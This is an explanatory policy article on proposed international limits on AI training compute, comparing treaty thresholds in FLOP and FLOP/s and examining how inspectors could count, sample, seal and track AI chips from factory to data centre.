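# International limits on AI compute: counting chips, checking military use and protecting civilian science

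## What is AI compute, and why would a treaty count it?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Since 2023 several groups have drafted international agreements that would count these chips, or cap the computation that may go into a single model, because they fear what more powerful AI could do. Any such agreement needs verification, which means ways for each party to check that the others comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, by a panel of independent scientists, calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

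### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from the chips that draw the images in video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job but did not develop from graphics chips. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, is the usual reference point. It cost $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A modern AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

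One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so operators connect thousands of them into a cluster. Each chip works on part of the same calculation, and fast network links carry intermediate results between them. In September 2024 the largest cluster in the world was Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since that site opened.

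The chips do two main jobs for AI, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the huge collection of numbers that make up the model. The chips run the model on examples, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust every weight slightly, and repeat. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing the weights. A large training run occupies a whole cluster for weeks or months, while inference consists of many small jobs that continue for as long as anyone uses the model.

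The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A year earlier, research and development took the larger share. The chips don't determine this split, so an inspector can't tell how much training a company does from the number of chips it has.

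### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the capacity of a chip or cluster. A slow machine can therefore complete a training run of any size if it has enough time.

The formula that connects them is short:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

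Peak FLOP/s is the maker's figure for the fastest the chip can go. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the chips reach in practice, and it always falls short of 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

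That is a modest run by current standards, but it already reaches the limit in one draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken the 1,000 chips in the example about forty years.

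Because the formula includes time, very different machines can reach the same total. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and sixteen H100s would need about five years. A treaty can set its limit in FLOP/s or in FLOP, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out, and the choice changes what inspectors have to find out. A limit in FLOP/s applies to the machine, so inspectors can check it by identifying the chips, even when the chips are idle. A limit in FLOP applies to the work the machine has done, so inspectors need a record of how long the chips ran, at what utilisation, and whether they spent the whole time on one model.

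Chips also perform operations faster on less precise numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The 10¹⁵ in the example is the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the rate is about 2 × 10¹⁵, according to the chip specifications in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), so the same 1,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in the same 30 days. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones over the past decade, so a treaty that set a figure in FLOP without specifying the precision would leave room for a dispute over a factor of two or four.

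### How much compute exists

AI chips differ widely in computing power, so simply counting them is a poor way to measure capacity. Analysts instead use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An Amazon Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

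Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to the latest total, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take three to six months after delivery to start running, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation then.

The number of physical chips is also close to 20 million, so the two units are easy to confuse. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", but their breakdown fits H100-equivalents much better. They assign 1.12 million, or 5.5%, to China, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5%. China's share of a count of physical chips would be far higher. Huawei alone made about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate of You and colleagues, who also cite analysts who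 think that in 2024 Nvidia shipped around a million H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market.

An inspector walking through a data centre could count the chips, but would have to identify each chip's model to work out their total capacity. The difference is large enough to matter in a negotiation, because a country with many weak chips would look much stronger by chip count than by capacity.

The total is also out of date. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running summary of its data, put annual growth at 2.6 times as of November 2026. If that pace held from the end of 2025, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter alone. Negotiators setting a ceiling would have to decide whether to freeze the stock as of a given day or leave room for chips already on order.

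These are estimates from company accounts, prices and press reports, since most makers do not publish their sales. For most individual entries, the upper end of the plausible range is about twice the lower end. The data cover the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leave out gaming GPUs, which some people also use for AI. The chips' locations are even less certain. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for China covers known purchases by Chinese companies and omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI later studied customs records and concluded that about 10% of the AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. An international register would replace such inferences with declarations that inspectors could check.

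Even a perfect count in H100-equivalents would miss part of what chips can do. The unit is based on theoretical arithmetic speed, but inference also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* accounts for these and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit arithmetic capacity. A cap in FLOP/s would therefore limit training more tightly than use.

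### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and in principle a treaty could try to limit any of them. Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because each chip is a physical object that someone has to manufacture, ship and plug in, and it can only be in one place at a time. Anyone who has a dataset or a training method can copy it in minutes and send it across a border without leaving a trace, and nobody can take back a method once it is published.

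The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for verifying compute because frontier models require it, large clusters are big enough to detect, and engineers know how to measure hardware capacity. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which is not possible with ideas. Chip production is concentrated enough that a workable system would need the consent of relatively few firms and governments. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board adds that the subject is contentious because some countries already use export controls to withhold chips from others.

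Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. Nvidia's sales figures imply an average price of about $25,000 per H100, so 1,000 of them cost about $25 million, not counting the building, cables or cooling. The chips and their supporting equipment draw between one and two megawatts. A wealthy individual could afford such a cluster but would struggle to hide it from suppliers, electricians and the utility company.

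The weak point in the argument for counting compute is that FLOP measures only the computation used to train a model, while governments worry about what the model can do. As algorithms and data improve, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft restricts some AI research as well as the size of training runs. Compliance with the research restrictions would be much harder to check, because inspectors can't count research the way they count chips.

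### Number, kind and purpose

Inspectors inside a data centre can ask three separate questions. The first is how many chips it holds and how powerful they are. The second is what kind of computation the chips are running, which could be training, inference, or something other than AI, such as a climate simulation. The third is what the results are for.

The supercomputer El Capitan, in California, shows how different a machine can look depending on whether one considers its number of chips, the kind of computation it runs or its purpose. It contains roughly 44,500 AMD chips of a type that You and colleagues include in their totals of AI chips, although AMD designed it mainly for scientific computing. El Capitan mostly runs physical simulations, chiefly to maintain the nuclear weapons of the United States, which no longer conducts nuclear tests and relies on simulation instead. Nobody could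 learn that purpose from the chips, since similar machines at other laboratories simulate molecules and weather.

With AI models, it is even harder to infer a computation's purpose from its kind. An agricultural institute might train a model to pick out diseased crops in aerial photographs, and an air force might train the same model on photographs of vehicles. The two runs could use the same chips, program and number of FLOP. A meter on the power cable or the network might well show that both were training runs, but it couldn't show which one was military, because the difference lies in the data and in what people do with the finished model.

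The Board's brief lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among the things that parties could verify today or in the near future. Whether a system serves medicine, finance or the military appears only in a wider list of what one might want to verify. Parties to a treaty can therefore count chips more easily than they can observe what the chips are used for, and a limit based on the count alone applies equally to a weapons programme and a cancer institute with the same hardware.

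## What limits have been proposed, and in what units?

The strictest proposals would ban training runs a thousand times smaller than those the most lenient would allow. All the proposals except the newest cap the FLOP used in a training run, and some also cap FLOP/s. The newest restricts what the finished AI can do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements and found numerical thresholds in only four. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the number to negotiators.

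### Six proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those trained with more than 10²¹. The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so today it would apply to DeepSeek-R1 and every larger model on sale. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved.

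The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it lets people keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and describes the monitoring. The developer submits the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, gives inspectors supervised access to the data, and supplies copies of the partly trained model on request. If an international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The later version is stricter and requires both American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve the run, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

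*A Narrow Path* (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP and set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. The lead author of *A Narrow Path* is again Miotti, whose proposed limit thus rose a thousandfold in two years. *Keep the Future Human* is an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs from 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

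The newest proposal is Plan A, set out as a year-by-year scenario in *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its authors recommend the plan but do not predict it, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in audited clusters. An *Executive summary* of the plan adds that all new training stops at first, while the parties negotiate.

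Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The blog's author wrote some of the scenario's text. In 2035 the countries pause again, with AI at the level of top human experts, and they restart in 2040.

| Proposal | Ban starts at | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Capacity limits in H100-equivalents |
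|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for post-training | 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Ban above 10,000; licence above 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Ban above 100,000; licence above 1,000 |
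| Plan A, 2026 | All new training at first, then a moving ceiling on capabilities | All training, in audited clusters | No fixed figure |

The last column shows each FLOP/s figure divided by 10¹⁵, the H100's approximate speed with 16-bit numbers. If a treaty counted 8-bit operations instead, the values in that column for *Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would be halved.

These limits would treat the same model differently. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would be illegal under either Miotti's treaty or MIRI's, but its developer wouldn't need a licence under *A Narrow Path*. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI estimates that there were about 30 such models as of 2025.

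A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of the runs that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, since the largest used about half as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. At that pace it doubles in about six months, which would be enough to close the gap. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

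### Limits on a training run

A limit in FLOP applies directly to what the drafters fear, the creation of a more capable model. The owner of a data centre can still buy any number of chips and use them for weather forecasting or for inference, which means running existing models. A government could therefore obey every FLOP threshold in the table and still run a million copies of a model it already had.

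Drafters also have to define an operation. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit operations, so read literally, it would exclude most of the computation in modern training. Under the better rule in the treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, inspectors count the operations in the format the developer used, convert them to their 16-bit equivalent, and use the higher of the two figures. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations equals only about 5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations but still counts as 10²⁴, so a developer gains no allowance by lowering the precision. Writing "operations" instead of "floating-point operations" would also cover the AI calculations that some chips can do with whole numbers.

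Another gap is that a developer could start from a finished model. Training that model took perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, so a comparatively small amount of further training could make it more capable than any model trained from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's proposal therefore bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training that improves a model after its initial run on a very large dataset, and the proposal's definition also includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

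The allowance applies to each run separately, so under MIRI's draft a company could train dozens of unrelated models at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each without reporting any of them. The draft partly addresses this by counting a large search that trains many versions of a model to find the best settings as one training run. Inspectors would still have to judge whether twenty similar experiments were one project.

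### Limits on a machine

*A Narrow Path* limits both the total compute of a training run, in FLOP, and the capacity of a cluster, in FLOP/s. By the formula in the previous section, the largest permitted cluster, 10,000 H100s, would need about eight years at 40% utilisation to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which the training ban begins. The FLOP/s limit is therefore much tighter for ordinary projects. It is a tenth of the capacity that Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

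Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher, and a cluster at that level could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. *Keep the Future Human* applies the ceiling to inference, so it covers part of what a training limit leaves out. But regulators would have to decide what counts as one AI. If a company runs a million copies of a model for separate customers in twenty data centres, their combined compute could far exceed the ceiling even though each copy stays well under it.

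Developers can get around capacity limits by dividing the work among sites. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on single data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and very fast internal networks. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, points to methods such as Google's DiPaCo, which spread training over machines with slower connections. A developer could use them to train a large model without any single site reaching the reporting level.

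### Limits on the stock of chips, or on their use

None of the proposals in the table would cap the number of chips a country may own. Such a cap would be the least targeted limit and the most complete, because it would restrict both training and inference.

Plan A, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project, projects that the United States and China would locate at least 98.5% of existing chips and move them to audited data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries in the scenario also trade permits for compute, which holds economic growth to one doubling a year. In the discussion after the release, one contributor preferred to rely mainly on heavy restrictions on chip supply, and guessed that these alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

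Percentages and absolute numbers lead to very different tolerances. If 1.5% of today's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents went uncounted, that would be 300,000, nearly 19,000 times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. In the main example of Gan's model, countries pause development without limiting chips, and their compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so either side could advance faster if it broke the deal.

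All these counts depend on the definition of an AI chip. Phones and laptops fall outside Plan A's main rules because they work badly when linked together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, the plan would add tradable permits for them or require makers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

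In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a different measure, the share of a company's compute that goes to each activity. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report these shares and let outside auditors check them. The plan is for companies, but a treaty could use the same measure. Compute is counted in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), weighted by the type of chip. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

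A limit on research's share of compute distinguishes building the next model from serving customers, which chip counts and capacity limits can't do. But it doesn't limit total compute, so a company that kept research at 20% and bought five times as many chips would do five times as much research. It also relies on the company's own records. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

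### The 16-chip rule

As a backup to its FLOP thresholds, MIRI's draft would require any cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. MIRI says that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university lab owns. It chose its thresholds to leave most household and personal use unaffected.

The text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a cluster broadly to prevent the division that Fenwick describes. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would come under the rule even if nobody had connected them. Owners may not split a larger cluster to avoid the rule, and governments would have 120 days to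 find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site.

The rule works by making a secret training run slow. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

and the time to reach each of MIRI's thresholds follows by division:

- 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts: about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10²³ FLOP, the ban on post-training: about six months
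- 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban on all training: about five years

These times halve with 8-bit numbers, which count in full under the treaty. The owner of a legal cluster could secretly start a run that required approval and pass the 10²² mark in nine to eighteen days. The rule gives real protection only against the largest runs, and it only delays those by two and a half to five years. Post-training is the weakest point, since a determined group could easily wait three to six months.

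### Is 16 too low?

In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, one reader objected that the limit was needlessly strict. The objection starts from the largest known training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or 1,981 years, far longer than anyone expects the ban to last. Since models of that size haven't caused a catastrophe, the critic argued, a treaty could safely allow anything that stayed well short of them. Suppose better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for such a model to a tenth, and suppose an unmonitored cluster should take at least 50 years to train one. The limit could then rise to about 64 H100s. Another reader added that 16 chips lack the memory for a frontier training run in any case.

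The authors replied that the disagreement was mostly about the compute target. Their ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the critic's figure, and they thought it better to assume 8-bit training. With those assumptions and the critic's 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the ban's threshold in about two years, and 64 in six months.

Both calculations are correct, so the remaining question is whether a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs banning at all. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, that a threshold set too high could be catastrophic, and that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. Current evidence supports the critic, because people already use much larger models every day.

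The proposal for 64 chips depends on algorithms improving only tenfold in 50 years, which another participant considered far too little. If they improved a hundredfold, 64 H100s could match today's largest run in about five years instead of 50. The critic's case for a higher limit today is reasonable, but 64 is no safer than 16 as a permanent limit. MIRI's annotated draft calls its figures best guesses that need further study, and notes that 16 is already twice the limit the book calls clearly safe.

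### What the limits would prevent

Most of the drafters want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI fears that such a system would lead to human extinction. The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The thresholds are a proxy for this capability, which nobody can yet measure in advance.

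Plan A also aims to prevent a single company or government from gaining irreversible power over everyone else. It therefore calls for ten or more companies in several countries to work under the same ceiling, with their research open to all. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and under the plan AI would keep advancing, but more slowly.

Armed forces appear in these texts mainly as one more possible developer of AI. Miotti is the most explicit, proposing to ban systems above the threshold for "civilian or military" purposes. MIRI's limits would bind the state itself, so a defence ministry couldn't train a model that companies were forbidden to train. It could still keep all its existing models and run them for planning, surveillance or targeting, as long as its larger clusters were in monitored facilities. MIRI does suggest one rule about use, which inspectors couldn't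 check by counting chips. As an early step towards the treaty, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the approach of counting and capping. It accuses both Washington and Beijing of treating AI as a class of weapons, and argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real contest is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. That is a good reason not to expect a FLOP limit to work like a limit on missiles. It is a weaker argument against the proposals themselves, which count one of those inputs, compute, and are intended to stop both soldiers and scientists from training a particular kind of model.

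## How would inspectors count the chips?

Inspectors couldn't examine 20 million chips one by one, so they would start from what each country reports and check a random sample in person. They would then have to update the count as companies install, move, repair and scrap chips. MIRI compares the in-person checks to inspections under START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and thinks the checks could start almost immediately with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

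### Declarations and the register

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure. Each country would submit a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the links between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Serial numbers matter because a country that reported only totals could show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

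The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. In the draft's timetable, governments find every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest take up to two years. Starting with the largest makes sense because they hold most of the capacity and could reach the training limits soonest. But until the search ends, inspectors who find an unlisted cluster of 50 chips won't know whether the government hid it or hadn't found it yet.

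Inspectors would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server manufacturers. Outsiders have to rely on estimates like those of Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that such work has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. More than a fifth still have no named owner, and knowing the owner doesn't reveal which building the chips are in.

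### The first inspection

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how a visit would work. They wrote for American export officials but suggest the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. Inspectors then choose chips at random, find them in the racks and compare the serial numbers with the inventory.

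Inspectors would be wise to also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register. Checks that start from the register can find missing chips, but not chips that the operator never declared.

Inspectors can't reliably identify a chip from the serial number on a label. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already left for China when inspectors came, so the smugglers set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm who their guides are, test whether the machines work and look for signs of tampering. The strongest check is attestation, which uses a secret cryptographic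 key stored inside a working chip to verify its identity.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes an American bill on chip smuggling for calling only for "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. The operator could also bring in borrowed chips to fill gaps. START dealt with this by freezing movements at a site soon after inspectors named it, and a chip treaty would need a similar rule.

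Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. A treaty between rivals would probably have to use a neutral office instead.

### How many chips to check

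Suppose that a share *d* of the chips on the register are missing. A chip chosen at random is then present with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* chips chosen independently are all present with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The chance that inspectors find at least one missing is therefore

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. If a fraction *d* is missing, a 95% chance takes roughly 3 divided by *d* checks. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work as well for a country with ten million chips as for a single site with 30,000.

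The table applies this to a world stock of 20.2 million chips, treating each as one H100-equivalent. The last column shows how long the missing chips would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban on training begins. It assumes that the cheating country connects all of them and runs them at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for 95% confidence | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
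|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202,000 | About 300 | 3.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | About 3,000 | 34 hours |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | About 30,000 | 14 days |
| 0.00008% | 16 | More than 3 million | 5 years |

A count that is 99.9% accurate would still miss about 20,000 chips. That is twice the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* would permit, and enough to repeat the biggest training run on record in about two years. Inspectors could realistically find a gap of that size by checking a sample of chips. If each check took ten minutes, ten inspectors could do 3,000 in a little over a week, not counting travel. Sampling is not a practical way to find a gap of 16 chips.

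The chance of noticing missing chips also depends on how inspectors spread their checks across sites. If they checked 300 chips at each of 100 sites of similar size, they would have a 95% chance of noticing a 1% shortfall at any one site. Together, those 30,000 checks would also give them a 95% chance of noticing a 0.01% shortfall spread evenly over all the sites.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a fake. If they recognised only half, as might happen with good replicas, they would need twice as many checks. Innocent discrepancies would also cause false alarms. If clerical errors affected one chip in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 would include three errors on average, and inspectors would have to investigate each one before accusing anybody. Because inspectors draw the sample from the register, they can't use it to find chips at sites that a country never declared.

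### Seals, repairs and scrap

Sampling shows what was in a building on one day. To keep the count valid between visits, inspectors could seal the cabinets and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

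One of Nvidia's densest systems puts 72 AI chips in a cabinet. Even if every AI chip in the world sat in such a cabinet, sealing the cabinets would take about 280,000 seals, twelve times the IAEA's total. Each camera could cover many cabinets, but operators might feed it false pictures. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre. They suggest cameras that sign their footage cryptographically and stand within view of one another, perhaps combined with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment.

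Technicians would also have to break seals to make repairs. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips per year. If that rate held worldwide, operators would replace about 90,000 chips a year, or roughly 250 a day. The yearly total is more than four times the 20,000-chip gap in the table, so a government could supply a secret cluster by reporting working chips as broken.

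To keep owners from hiding working chips by reporting them as broken or surplus, MIRI's draft treaty would count every such chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Owners couldn't salvage or resell parts without permission. To move chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the transfer. These rules would delay companies that now return faulty servers to the manufacturer the same day. An approved store of spare chips at each large site would remove much of the delay.

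### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to count than existing ones because few plants can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run.

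Inspectors could watch several stages of chip production. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package. Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company can do this at a comparable scale.

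Because different companies carry out these stages, inspectors could compare their records. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so a packaging plant that received five million stacks for H100s should account for about a million chips, including any it rejected. Inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed, or a plant could label good chips as failures. Each chip that passed would get an entry in the register before it left the plant.

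The route from factory to data centre is harder to follow. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone could trace every sale under current export rules, and note that companies can forge the documents. A treaty could shorten the route by allowing sales only to declared sites. Customs records would also help by showing whether a country had imported far more chips than its declared sites could hold. But a country can avoid this check by making its own chips, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

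China is the country most able to do so. Huawei's 1.25 million AI chips from 2024 and 2025 were roughly 6% of the physical AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China includes imported chips, so it doesn't measure what Chinese factories make.

Huawei also allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC in Taiwan, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei's 910C processor combines two of these chips, so this would be enough for about a million processors. An accurate count at the factory therefore isn't enough if nobody verifies who the customer is.

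China's own plants make advanced chips with older lithography machines, so ASML's sales of its newest machines are a poor guide to how many chips China can produce. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, packaging plants and memory makers as well as to those in Taiwan and South Korea. MIRI's draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. To keep its plants running, China would have to let inspectors into the industry it is building to escape American export controls. Chinese production is still small enough to count if inspectors are given access.

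### Checking location from a distance

Chips could also report where they are. The leading method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server records the delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would not work because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

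Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Cables and routers slow signals, so operators can set a shorter maximum distance by assuming normal network speeds. But a cheat with an unusually fast private line could then make a distant chip appear closer than it is.

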